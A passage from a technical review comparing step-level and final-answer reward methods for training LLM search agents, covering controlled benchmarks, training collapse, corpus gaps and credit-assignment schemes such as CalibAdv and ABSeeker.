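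In one example, the agent must find which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. Its first search found that the monarch was Naratheinkha and that a king named Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Coverage is therefore 2/3, but coverage with prerequisites is only 1/3, because the fact about the dynasty depends on knowing who the father was. If a later search finds that Narathu was the father, that search gets credit for both this fact and the one about the dynasty.

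A search's score is the amount by which it raises the signal above its previous maximum. For total credit, Huang and colleagues added the scores to the final reward with a weight of 0.25. For local credit, they compared each search with the same search in the other rollouts and used a weight of 0.5.

The local credit goes only to the query's tokens, but its total depends on the length of the whole search command, including the surrounding code. If the command has 30 tokens and the query has 10, each query token gets three times the credit it would get if the total were spread over the whole command. A normalized score of +0.87 then adds 0.5 × 0.87 × 3 = 1.3 to each query token's advantage, about as much as a correct answer might add.

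The test set had 3,197 questions from the seven usual sets. With only the final-answer reward, average F1 was 51.25.

| Signal | Total credit | Local credit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

All six versions outperformed the final-answer reward. With total credit, the choice of signal hardly mattered. With local credit, coverage gained 3.09 points, while answer match, which needs no passage labels, gained 2.26, almost three quarters as much. Local coverage raised F1 from 46.26 to 51.07 on multi-hop questions, but only from 56.65 to 57.88 on single-hop questions.

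### What happened when credit went to the wrong search

Local credit might help only because it adds variety to the updates. To test this, Huang and colleagues kept the total credit the same but shuffled it among rollouts of the same question, so a query often received the credit earned by another rollout's query at the same step. They also tried giving local credit only in tied groups, or only in groups whose answers had different scores. The table shows average F1.

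| Where local credit applies | Coverage | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 54.34 | 53.51 |
| All groups, shuffled | 52.22 | 50.39 |
| Only groups with different answer scores | 54.02 | 52.07 |
| Only tied groups | 52.07 | 51.32 |

Shuffling removed about two thirds of the gain from coverage, and shuffled answer match did worse than no step score. Shuffling the coverage credit lowered performance by 3.73 points on multi-hop questions, compared with 0.39 on single-hop questions. It therefore matters which search gets the credit. The test may understate this effect because the shuffle could leave a credit where it was. That might also explain why shuffled coverage still did about a point better than the final-answer reward alone.

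Adding coverage credit only in tied groups raised F1 by 0.82 points over the final-answer reward, while adding it only in the other groups raised F1 by 2.77 points. The smaller gain in tied groups is surprising, since ties are a main reason for using step rewards. Telling good searches from bad ones seems useful even when the final reward already provides a signal.

Ties were common. Huang and colleagues found tied answer scores in 332 of 768 groups (43%) from short training runs, and in 77 of 128 groups (60%) in a smaller sample from later in training. But coverage with prerequisites distinguished the rollouts in only 63 of the 332 tied groups, and answer match did so in only 49. In the rest, all the rollouts had made the same progress by these measures, often none.

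ECA's likelihood scores, by contrast, gave a signal in nearly every group where all the answers were wrong, because a likelihood changes with almost any new document. It's unclear whether such small changes are worth learning from. Giving credit only in tied groups removes most of the credit, and Huang and colleagues didn't increase the rest to compensate. The test therefore doesn't show that credit in tied groups is less useful per update.

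### Whether prerequisites should count

Huang and colleagues conclude that requiring prerequisites helps with total credit and hurts with local credit. The improvement with total credit is 0.18 points (52.64 to 52.82), which is too small to mean much.

The drop with local credit is larger, from 54.34 to 52.96, plausibly because some credit goes to the wrong query. In the Burma example, the query that found the dynasty gets no credit for it, and a later query gets credit for a fact it didn't retrieve. The shuffling that did so much harm misplaces credit in a similar way, but more severely.

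However, the rule rarely made a difference. Huang and colleagues checked 7,680 rollouts, and coverage exceeded coverage with prerequisites at some point in only 310 (4%). A later search unlocked credit for an earlier find in only 21. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so one changed score also affects the other four rollouts. Even so, it would be surprising if so few cases explained the whole 1.4 points, and some of it may be chance.

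### More evidence, but no clear improvement in using it

Huang and colleagues tested two of the agents on 1,200 new questions of the same artificial kind. The agent trained with local coverage credit retrieved 31.97% of the required evidence on average, compared with 27.51% for the agent trained only on final answers. It found none of the evidence for 551 questions, versus 616 for the other agent, and all of it for 167, versus 142. It ran only slightly more searches, 2.55 per question instead of 2.45, so most of the improvement must come from better queries.

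When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good. The training seems to have improved how the agent finds evidence but not how it uses it. This makes sense because the extra credit went only to query tokens, not to the reasoning that follows a search. The comparison is rough, though, because the two agents found a given share of the evidence, such as half, on different sets of questions.

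One pair of rollouts also shows an agent trained with coverage credit collecting evidence it didn't need. The question was where a historian of film had been a professor since 1966. This agent found Robert Rosenstone and the California Institute of Technology with its first search. It then searched again and retrieved the annotated passage about his career, which raised its coverage from 0.5 to 1 but added nothing to the answer. The other agent needed three searches to find Rosenstone and then answered correctly with a coverage of 0.5. Huang and colleagues picked this pair because the first agent reached full coverage with fewer searches, so the pair doesn't show how often this behaviour happens, but one would expect it from a reward for finding particular passages.

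### How far the results carry

The study used one 4-billion-parameter model and one search engine, and it reports one score per condition with no spread across runs. For an exact-match score near 42%, the sampling of 3,197 test questions alone gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, although comparing agents on the same questions reduces this somewhat. Local credit has a higher exact-match score than total credit for coverage (42.63 to 41.19), but a slightly lower one for coverage with prerequisites (41.41 to 41.54). Huang and colleagues also used the seven question sets for development decisions, which may have favoured their final methods.

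Local and total credit differed in both strength and placement. Total credit had a weight of 0.25, which cancels out in tied groups, while local credit had a weight of 0.5 and an extra factor for the length of the search command. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would match the strength of the updates. The shuffled runs used the same amount of credit as the unshuffled ones, so they are the study's best evidence that placement matters.

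In ECA, crediting only the query gave worse results than GRPO. Wang and colleagues also tried spreading the credit over the whole rollout. The table shows exact match scores for ECA-Step with the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Tokens that get the step credit | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.19 |
| Query only | 35.27 |
| Whole rollout | 36.42 |
| Query and the reasoning before it | 38.05 |

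In both experiments, crediting the search that earned the reward worked better than spreading credit across the whole rollout. The results differ on whether to credit the query alone. Crediting only the query worked best in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but they never tried including the reasoning before it, which might have worked even better. The two experiments also used different models and signals, and ECA passes credit for later searches back to earlier ones. An early search often leads to later evidence because of the plan the agent wrote in its reasoning, so leaving out the reasoning may do more harm in ECA. Neither paper tests this explanation.

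## Step rewards against final-answer rewards in controlled comparisons

Papers that introduce a step reward nearly always report a gain over final-answer training. But they often give the new method different training questions, a different search engine or more rollouts than the baseline, and some copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper. When researchers hold these factors equal, the results are mixed.

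### A bonus for retrieving the answer

An early test, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, May 2025), compared Qwen2.5 base models trained with and without a bonus for retrieving the answer. Jin also led the work on Search-R1, which used the same training questions and the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

With the 3B model, a rollout earned 1 for a correct answer in valid format, 0.8 for a correct answer in invalid format, 0.2 for a wrong answer in valid format and 0 otherwise. The bonus raised the 0.2 reward to 0.3 if the reference answer appeared in any retrieved passage. With the 7B model, it raised the reward for a wrong answer in valid format from 0.4 to 0.5. The table gives average exact match over the seven question sets.

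| Training | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 3B | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| GRPO, 3B | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| PPO, 7B | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.420 | 0.410 |

With PPO, the bonus lowered the 3B model's score on every question set and the 7B model's score on six of the seven. With GRPO, it made little difference. Jin and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 0.5, which did worse than 0.1. They conclude that the final-answer reward already gives enough signal, because an agent that retrieves the right information is more likely to answer correctly.

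However, they tested only one crude signal. The bonus goes to every token in the rollout, including the wrong answer. In the Curious question, the search that solves the first hop gets no bonus, because the passage that names Britney Spears doesn't contain "McComb". Some HotpotQA questions have the answer "no", which a simple text match would find inside words like "north". Only wrong answers can get the bonus, so it narrows the reward gap between right and wrong answers but doesn't distinguish a correct answer found through research from a lucky guess.

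The same signal can help when it affects the update differently. Huang and colleagues raised F1 by 2.26 points by crediting the query that had retrieved the answer. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from using the signal to adjust GRPO's advantages by at most 10%.

Their method, GCA, starts from an identity. Take a group of $n$ rollouts in which a share $p$ retrieved the answer. Let $\Delta$ be the success rate of those rollouts minus the success rate of the others, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

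$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{retrieved}} A_i = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

So GRPO gives the rollouts that found the evidence a higher average advantage only to the extent that they answer correctly more often than the others. Suppose two of four rollouts retrieve "McComb, Mississippi", but one of them misreads the passage and answers incorrectly. Of the other two, one guesses correctly from memory. The success rate is 50% with or without the evidence, so $\Delta$ is 0. The two rollouts that found the evidence have advantages of +0.87 and −0.87, which average to 0.

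GCA rescales advantages without ever changing their sign. It multiplies the advantage of a search that finds the answer by up to 1.05 when the advantage is positive, and by as little as 0.95 when it is negative. The two searches then get advantages of +0.91 and −0.82, a small net advantage of +0.09 in favour of retrieving evidence. GCA also assigns more of the penalty for a wrong answer to the answer itself, and gives slightly less credit to repeated searches and to correct answers that don't use evidence the agent could have found.

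GCA raised average exact match over the Search-R1 baseline from 37.4 to 43.1 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 46.3 to 52.6 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The GCA figures are means of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.3. Liu and colleagues ran the baseline themselves with the same prompts and retriever. They penalized drift more strongly for GCA, but the stronger penalty did not improve the baseline. Jin and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against adding a retrieval bonus to the total reward, but not against using retrieval as a training signal.

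### Four methods in one codebase

Most papers that introduce a step-reward method test only that method against a baseline. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao et al., May 2026) reimplemented four methods in one codebase: Search-R1 (here GRPO with exact match on the final answer), GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO. All four used the same 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with eight rollouts per question and at most four searches. The test had 4,125 questions from five datasets, and each agent answered every question four times.

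The comparison was repeated with three models and two formats for calling the search engine. The Hermes format writes each call as structured data and matches how Qwen's developers trained the two chat models. The Search-R1 format puts the query between simple tags. The base model couldn't learn the Hermes format, which left five of the six settings. The table gives average exact match.

| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
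|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Search-R1 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

Final-answer training scored highest in three of the five settings, although its lead over IGPO in the first row is too small to mean much. Final-answer training and GiGPO both average 44.4 across all five, compared with 42.6 for Tree-GRPO and 38.7 for IGPO.

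IGPO's results varied the most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak model's likelihood of the correct answer is too noisy to show whether a search helped. That could explain the base model's result, where the agent ended up running exactly one search per question. It is less convincing for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the IGPO paper reported a large gain with that model, so some other difference between the two setups must matter.

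Some of the rankings also change with batch size. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Search-R1 format, increasing the batch size from 32 to 64 questions raised the score for final-answer training from 39.6 to 44.9 and moved the method from third place to first. With Qwen3-8B and the Hermes format, it came first at all five batch sizes from 32 to 512. The learning rate wasn't the same across methods, because Zhao and colleagues varied it to prevent collapse.

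The comparison doesn't include methods that use gold passages or judge models, so it can't be used to assess StepSearch or CW-GRPO. It does show that a step reward can do worse than no step reward, even when the researchers running the comparison have no method of their own to promote.

### Training questions without evidence

Zhao and colleagues also found that the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, which Search-R1 and many later agents search, lacked 295,331 of the supporting documents for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Of the 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had gold evidence that no search could retrieve.

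During final-answer training, the agent answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. In 831 cases every rollout was correct, so GRPO made no update, just as it would if every rollout had failed. The other 866 groups contained both right and wrong answers and did change the model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that most of these correct answers came from memory, so the updates rewarded guessing and any searches that came before the guess. Some may instead have come from another page with the same fact, since the corpus can contain the answer even when the gold passage is missing.

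They added the missing documents and retrained all four methods on Qwen3-8B. The next table gives average exact match. The first two columns use the completed corpus for testing, so they differ only in training.

| Method | Old corpus in training | Completed corpus in training | Old corpus in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7 | 49.5 | 36.2 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 47.2 | 36.9 |
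| IGPO | 43.7 | 49.1 | 36.4 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.6 | 35.8 |

Training on the completed corpus raised scores by 2 to 6 points. Zhao and colleagues say this exceeds the differences between the algorithms, though the best and worst methods are almost 5 points apart with the completed corpus. With the old corpus in both training and testing (last column), all four methods score within about 1 point of each other, and Search-R1 falls from first place to third. Comparisons in other papers that use the old corpus can therefore easily miss a real difference or rank the wrong method first.

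In another test, they dropped the 3,321 questions and trained on the rest. The choice of training corpus then made little difference, which confirms that the missing documents were the cause. Search-R1 scored about 46 in these runs, so removing more than a third of the training questions was better than keeping them without the evidence.

IGPO gained the most from dropping these questions, 3 to 4 points compared with about 2 for Search-R1, and now scored highest of the four, by 0.8 points with one corpus and 1.8 with the other. A likely reason is that a final-answer reward changes the model only in groups whose results differ, while information gain gives a signal in almost every group. If the evidence is missing, IGPO still learns from whichever irrelevant passage happened to raise the likelihood of the answer. These runs also weaken the case for final-answer training, because removing a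 known defect in the data changed which method scored highest.

Rewarding guesses may also teach an agent to rely on its memory. Liu and colleagues measured how often a correct answer appeared in the text the agent had retrieved. On Bamboogle, this share fell from 84.0% before training to 42.9% after final-answer training, even though the agent answered more questions correctly. Averaged over the seven question sets, the share was 76.9% with final-answer training and 93.4% with GCA. GCA tests whether the corpus contains the answer, and excludes a rollout from the update if the agent answered correctly but no search could have found the evidence.

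### How the four agents searched

Step rewards should at least improve the searches, even if the answers don't get better. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 2,000 new questions with marked evidence, using the agents based on Qwen3-8B in the Hermes format. At every step, they gave the untrained model the same search history and asked it to write the next query. They compared the two queries on recall (the share of supporting documents retrieved) and overlap (the share of documents that earlier steps had already returned). All figures are percentages except the number of searches.

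| | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 64.0 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 59.5 |
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, trained agent | 37.2 | 49.6 | 43.1 | 39.8 |
| Recall, untrained model | 41.7 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Overlap, trained agent | 4.2 | 10.5 | 40.2 | 26.5 |
| Overlap, untrained model | 7.9 | 7.6 | 36.0 | 8.7 |

Only GiGPO learned to write queries that found more of the evidence than the untrained model's would have. The other three agents' queries found less, although for IGPO the difference is tiny. Final-answer training lowered recall the most, but it was the only method that reduced overlap.

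IGPO's agent repeated itself the most. It ran three searches per question and had already seen 40% of the documents it retrieved. But with the untrained model's queries at the same points, 36% would still have been repeats, so the wording of the queries explains little of the repetition. Mostly, the agent kept searching after it had found what it could. It still had the highest exact match of the four on these questions, so the extra searches took time but apparently didn't reduce accuracy.

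By contrast, training made Tree-GRPO's queries more repetitive. Their overlap was 26.5%, whereas the untrained model's queries would have had an overlap of 8.7% given the same histories.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to how each method assigns credit. GiGPO's discount gives an action more credit if the rollout ends soon after it, which encourages short rollouts. They argue that when the final answer is wrong, IGPO's step rewards dominate the update and push the agent to search too much. Tree-GRPO only compares branches, so it neither penalises nor encourages extra searches. Search-R1 rewards only the final result, and the search strategy emerges from that.

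The explanation for GiGPO fits the results well, since its agents averaged between 1.6 and 1.7 searches in all five settings. The explanation for IGPO does not, because its agents made from 1.0 to 3.0 searches depending on the model and format. Even the Qwen3-8B agent dropped from 3.0 searches to 1.5 when the batch size was 64 instead of 32. IGPO's normalisation can also count against rollouts with more searches. Rewarding every step can evidently lead to repeated searching, but it doesn't always do so.

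### Why published gains are often larger

Several changes unrelated to step rewards shift scores by as much as a typical published gain. The next table shows average exact match before and after each change, in every case for agents trained without step rewards.

| Change | Model | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a reward for valid format | Qwen2.5-3B base, PPO | 30.3 | 38.9 | Jin and colleagues |
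| Exact instead of approximate document lookup | Qwen2.5-7B base, PPO | 37.9 | 43.0 | Jin and colleagues |
| Hermes instead of Search-R1 format | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 42.4 | 49.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Adding the missing documents in training | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 43.7 | 49.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Batch of 64 questions instead of 32 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 39.6 | 44.9 | Zhao and colleagues |

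The first row shows how copying a published baseline can exaggerate a method's gain. SLATE's 3B agent scored 39.6, more than 9 points above the published Search-R1 score of 30.3. But the same PPO training with a small reward for valid format reaches 38.9, so SLATE's advantage over a well-tuned final-answer reward could be less than a point. The format reward added 8.6 points to the 3B base model but only 0.9 to the instruction-tuned version, which could already follow a format. A step reward that also checks format will therefore appear to help much more on a base model.

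Copied scores can also mislead in the other direction. Liu and colleagues list GiGPO with an average of 42.1, compared with 37.4 for their own Search-R1 run. The whole lead comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but counts as much as each of the other sets in the average. GiGPO scored 64.1 on it and Search-R1 scored 28.0. On the other six sets, Search-R1 is slightly ahead, with an average of 38.9 to GiGPO's 38.4.

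An agent's scores also depend on its search engine. Jin and colleagues trained an agent on the 2018 corpus and then tested it with Google. Its exact-match score rose from 42.4% to 56.0% on Bamboogle and from 26.5% to 60.3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The original IGPO experiments used Google in training too. An agent searching the live web is much less likely to get questions it can't find evidence for, which should suit a reward that measures evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested only a local corpus because web searches cost too much, so their poor results for IGPO don't refute the original ones.

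The number of searches also differs. The IGPO experiments allowed up to ten rounds, while the agents in Zhao and colleagues' comparison averaged three searches at most. When an agent searches only once or twice, there are few steps to divide credit among.

Group size should matter too, since at a success rate of 20%, 41% of groups of four would tie, but only 3% of groups of sixteen would. *ARBOR* (2026), which introduces another step reward for search agents, calls such ties a major bottleneck for final-answer training. But IGPO reports a large gain even with groups of sixteen, so ties can't be the whole explanation. Methods that sample extra continuations need a further control, since a baseline would also improve with more rollouts. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* includes one, a version of GRPO that uses the same amount of extra sampling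 for ordinary rollouts.

StepSearch trained on a ninth as many questions as Search-R1, but this is weak evidence that step rewards make training more data-efficient, because final-answer training doesn't need all of Search-R1's questions either. In Jin and colleagues' experiments with PPO and a 3B base model, final-answer training reached an average score of 0.373 with 1,000 questions and 0.384 with 10,000, close to the 0.389 it reached with the full set.

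### Why final-answer training collapses

Many of the baselines in these comparisons collapsed during training. If a simple fix prevents this, some of the advantage of step rewards may disappear.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trace the collapse to lazy likelihood displacement. GRPO is meant to make correct rollouts more likely, but their probability may barely rise, or even fall. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) first defined this effect for models that answer without tools.

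This happens because right and wrong rollouts share much of their text. If every rollout in a group opens with the same good query, the advantages on that query add up to zero, so training doesn't reinforce it. If the correct rollout words its query slightly differently, lowering the probability of the similar queries in the wrong rollouts can also lower the probability of the correct rollout's query.

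The effect grows as the text becomes less likely. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient on its score is proportional to $1-p$, so a token with a probability of 10% gets nine times the gradient of one with 90%. As penalties make good queries less likely, later penalties affect them more, which Deng and colleagues call a death spiral.

They tracked this in a 3B model trained on Natural Questions. From update 60 to 120, the likelihood of correct rollouts slowly fell while the reward was still rising. After that, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. In a separate test, they applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time and measured how the likelihood of its correct rollouts changed. Late in training, it fell for more than half of the questions. By update 140, about 60% of wrong rollouts opened with a search that returned the same documents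 as a correct rollout's search, so GRPO was often penalising good searches.

Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty whenever an update makes a good action less likely. For token $k$ of an action, let $d_k$ be the fall in its log-probability since the rollout was sampled. The penalty for the action is

$$\sum_k \max(0, d_k) \quad \text{if } \sum_k d_k > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose an action has three tokens whose log-probabilities change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The action as a whole became less likely, so the penalty is the sum of the two decreases, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the second token's log-probability had risen by 0.5 instead, the action would have become more likely overall and there would be no penalty. LLDS applies the penalty to rollouts with a positive or zero advantage, averages it over their tokens, and gives it a weight of 0.2 in most runs. It needs no labels, judge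 or extra rollouts.

Deng and colleagues found that plain GRPO collapsed within 300 updates with all four models they tried, while LLDS kept training stable. LLDS averaged 0.441 exact match with the 3B instruction-tuned model and 0.483 with the 7B one. Tree-GRPO, the best step-level method in their tables, scored 0.424 and 0.439. They conclude that final-answer rewards are enough once training is stable.

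The LLDS paper's gains over GRPO are less certain, because it copied the GRPO scores from the Search-R1 paper. With the 7B base model, LLDS scored 0.480 and the copied baseline scored 0.350. Jin and colleagues achieved more than half of that gain with plain GRPO and a format reward, scoring 0.420.

### Softening the penalties on good searches

*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, which estimated how often GRPO penalises good steps, provides a better-matched comparison. Wu and colleagues trained LLDS, four step-level methods and their own fix, CalibAdv, on the same questions with the same retriever. The table shows average F1 over the seven question sets for Qwen2.5-7B, and the update, out of 205, at which training collapsed.

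| Method | Average F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.15 | 58 |
| GiGPO | 47.79 | None |
| StepSearch | 48.36 | – |
| MT-GRPO | 50.59 | None |
| Tree-GRPO | 52.47 | 147 |
| LLDS | 54.70 | None |
| CalibAdv | 56.70 | None |

The Search-R1 score comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, when the agent had trained on little more than a quarter of the data. Two of the four step-level methods still scored lower. LLDS, which uses only final-answer rewards, scored higher than all four. It also scored higher than Search-R1 with a 3B Llama model, but with Qwen2.5-3B it produced no usable agent. Wu and colleagues think the LLDS penalty kept the Qwen model too close to its starting behaviour.

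The table may be unfair to StepSearch. Wu and colleagues describe its reward as a comparison between the agent's queries and reference queries, and don't mention its information gain. In StepSearch's own experiments, the query comparison was the part of the reward that helped least.

CalibAdv makes three changes to GRPO. The main one reduces the penalties on good searches in failed rollouts. For each question, CalibAdv collects all the documents that correct rollouts retrieved. For each search in a failed rollout, it computes the share $c$ of retrieved documents that are in this collection, and multiplies the negative advantage by $1-c$. In the Kentwood rollout, if all three passages from the first search also appeared in the McComb rollout, the search's advantage would go from −0.5 to 0. If only one of the three passages from the second search appeared there, that search's advantage would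 go from −0.5 to −0.33. Searches that largely repeat earlier ones keep the full penalty.

The second change applies to the answer step. Wu and colleagues found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones almost throughout training, so they scale up the positive ones until the two balance. The third change is tiny and concerns the opening tag that starts the reasoning in every rollout. Right and wrong rollouts give this tag conflicting training signals, so CalibAdv writes it into the prompt and the model no longer trains on it.

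| Version, Qwen2.5-7B | Average F1 | Nonsensical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.15 | Training collapsed |
| With the tag in the prompt | 52.63 | 7.4% |
| And softer penalties on good searches | 56.25 | 6.7% |
| And balanced answer step | 56.70 | 0% |

Moving one tag into the prompt added 3.5 points, more than GiGPO, StepSearch, MT-GRPO or Tree-GRPO gained over the same baseline. Softening the penalties added another 3.6. When Wu and colleagues instead halved every negative advantage on a search, whether the search was good or bad, the agent still reached 55.1, so distinguishing good searches from bad ones accounted for about 1.6 of the 3.6 points.

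The improvement also depends on how early the baseline, GRPO, collapses. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO collapsed after 28% of training and CalibAdv gained 7.6 points. With the Llama model, GRPO collapsed after 20% and the gain was 6.6 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO lasted for 71% of training and the gain was only 2.6 points.

CalibAdv has no separate step reward, but it uses the other rollouts to score individual searches with almost no extra computation. Human annotators judged 89% of the searches with $c = 1$ to be helpful. When Wu and colleagues replaced the scores with judgments from DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, average F1 rose from 56.70 to 56.74, but each update took 67% longer and the run needed three times as many GPUs.

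This shortcut needs at least one good answer in the group. For most of training, 25 to 30% of groups had none, so CalibAdv had no documents to compare with and left the penalties on their searches unchanged. Telling good searches from bad ones in those groups requires another signal, such as gold passages, the likelihood of the reference answer or a judge.

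## Assigning credit in searches of dozens of steps

Most questions in the comparisons so far need only a few searches, but those in BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, often need dozens. The benchmark's 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions, and BrowseComp's creators confirmed that ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent couldn't answer them. Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALCA* that many candidate answers meet some of a question's conditions but not all, so the agent has to keep rewording its queries and ruling candidates out.

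The strongest general models now do well on BrowseComp. Dou and colleagues list 83.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The smaller open models that researchers train with step credit mostly score below 40%. Papers on these models usually also report results on BrowseComp-ZH (a Chinese counterpart), xbench-DeepSearch (about 100 questions per edition), and the 103 text-only questions of GAIA (a test for general assistants).

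### What changes when a search gets long

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (not the Huang and colleagues study with the same main title), Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that took about 38 steps per BrowseComp question. Failed searches tend to be longer. When the team used a larger model to generate training examples from difficult questions, its correct rollouts averaged 20.5 tool calls and its wrong ones 65.5. A final-answer reward penalizes every action in a failed search equally.

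Successes are also rare, so more groups tie. In Dou and colleagues' training, about 66% of groups tied.

*STAMP* found that 83.5% of steps in correct rollouts produced none of the evidence the verifier checked for, while 7.0% of steps in wrong rollouts produced some.

The earlier ways of scoring a step are harder to use in searches this long. Nobody can mark every useful page on the live web as a gold passage. GiGPO needs two agents to reach exactly the same state, which rarely happens. An early clue may be many links away from the answer, so finding it may hardly change the answer's likelihood. *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested IGPO, which rewards changes in that likelihood, with an 8B agent. IGPO scored 32.2% on BrowseComp-ZH, slightly below GRPO's 32.9%, but did better than GRPO on GAIA.

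Trying alternative continuations also adds training time. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* estimates that training on a full tree with two branches at each split would take 160 times as long as training on GRPO's ordinary rollouts. The paper labels this estimate Tree-GRPO, but Tree-GRPO branches at only a few random steps, so the figure overstates that method's training time. In the same paper, ARPO, which branches selectively, took 24% longer than GRPO and scored lower on all four benchmarks.

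Six methods from 2026 instead prepare a short list or graph of intermediate facts for every question before training. They differ in where they get the facts and how they use them to assign credit.

### ABSeeker works back from the answer

*ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question and its verified answer. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, searches the web for the facts that connect the two. For a question whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe, the model recovered six clues, including that ceramides are the ingredient in question, that L'Oréal bought the brand, and that L'Oréal's founder, Eugène Schueller, graduated in 1904.

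The same model then scores every step of a rollout against the clues. Each step starts at 1.0, and the model adds or subtracts points based on what the step does.

| What the step does | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the correct answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

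The final score can't go below 0 or above 2. In a failed rollout on the CeraVe question, step 22 scored 1.8 for linking ceramides to CeraVe. Step 56 scored 0.2 because the agent abandoned CeraVe for a wrong candidate, and step 64 scored 0 for submitting a wrong answer.

ABSeeker uses the scores twice. It first fine-tunes the model on 5,500 correct and 3,000 wrong example rollouts, giving the tokens of a step more weight if the step scored well. A step with a score of 2 counts 1.76 times as much as a neutral one, and a step with a score of 0 counts 0.24 times as much. Then it trains the agent with a version of GRPO in which the step scores replace the final-answer reward. It normalizes the scores within the group of rollouts and passes later scores back to earlier steps:

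$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\,\hat r_k, \qquad \gamma = 0.25$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is the normalized score of step $k$.

### Credit for a search that found nothing

Suppose the question asks for the birthplace of the singer whose perfume was the best-selling fragrance in department stores in 2004. Working back from the answer, McComb, gives three clues: the perfume is Curious, the singer is Britney Spears, and Spears was born in McComb. The table shows an invented rollout that ends with the wrong answer, from a group whose step scores are assumed to have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

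| Step | Score | Normalized | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for a 2004 perfume by Avril Lavigne and finds none | 1.0 | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| 2. Rules out Lavigne, searches for sales figures and finds nothing useful | 1.4 | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| 3. Searches for singers' perfumes and finds Curious and Spears | 2.0 | +2.25 | +2.02 |
| 4. Searches for Spears's home town and finds Kentwood | 1.0 | −0.25 | −0.94 |
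| 5. Answers Kentwood | 0.0 | −2.75 | −2.75 |

The first search found nothing, but the agent needed it to rule out Lavigne. The search's own normalized score is slightly negative because 1.0 is below the group's mean. The credit passed back from step 2 makes its advantage slightly positive.

This protection fades quickly because $\gamma = 0.25$ removes three quarters of the credit at every step. If the agent had needed another neutral search between steps 1 and 2, the first search would have an advantage of −0.23. For the same reason, a step three places before the final answer gets only 1/64 of the answer's score, so the training signal for early searches comes almost entirely from the clues.

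The judge may also give empty searches more credit than this table suggests. Its prompt awards the 0.8 points to a step that "investigates" a correct clue, so a query about such a clue could earn them even if it returns nothing.

Lu and colleagues say that their method suppresses redundant steps, but the scoring rules don't penalize redundancy, so a pointless repeat gets 1.0, the same score as sensible exploration.

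Their ablation replaces each half of the method with its standard version. With ordinary fine-tuning, the agent scored 28.5% on BrowseComp and 66.0% on GAIA. With step-weighted fine-tuning, it scored 30.8% and 72.8%. Both versions of GRPO then started from the better model, so that comparison isolates the effect of the step scores. They didn't test a judge that has the answer but no clues, which would show whether recovering the clues is worth the effort.

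### STAMP traces citations to the search that found them

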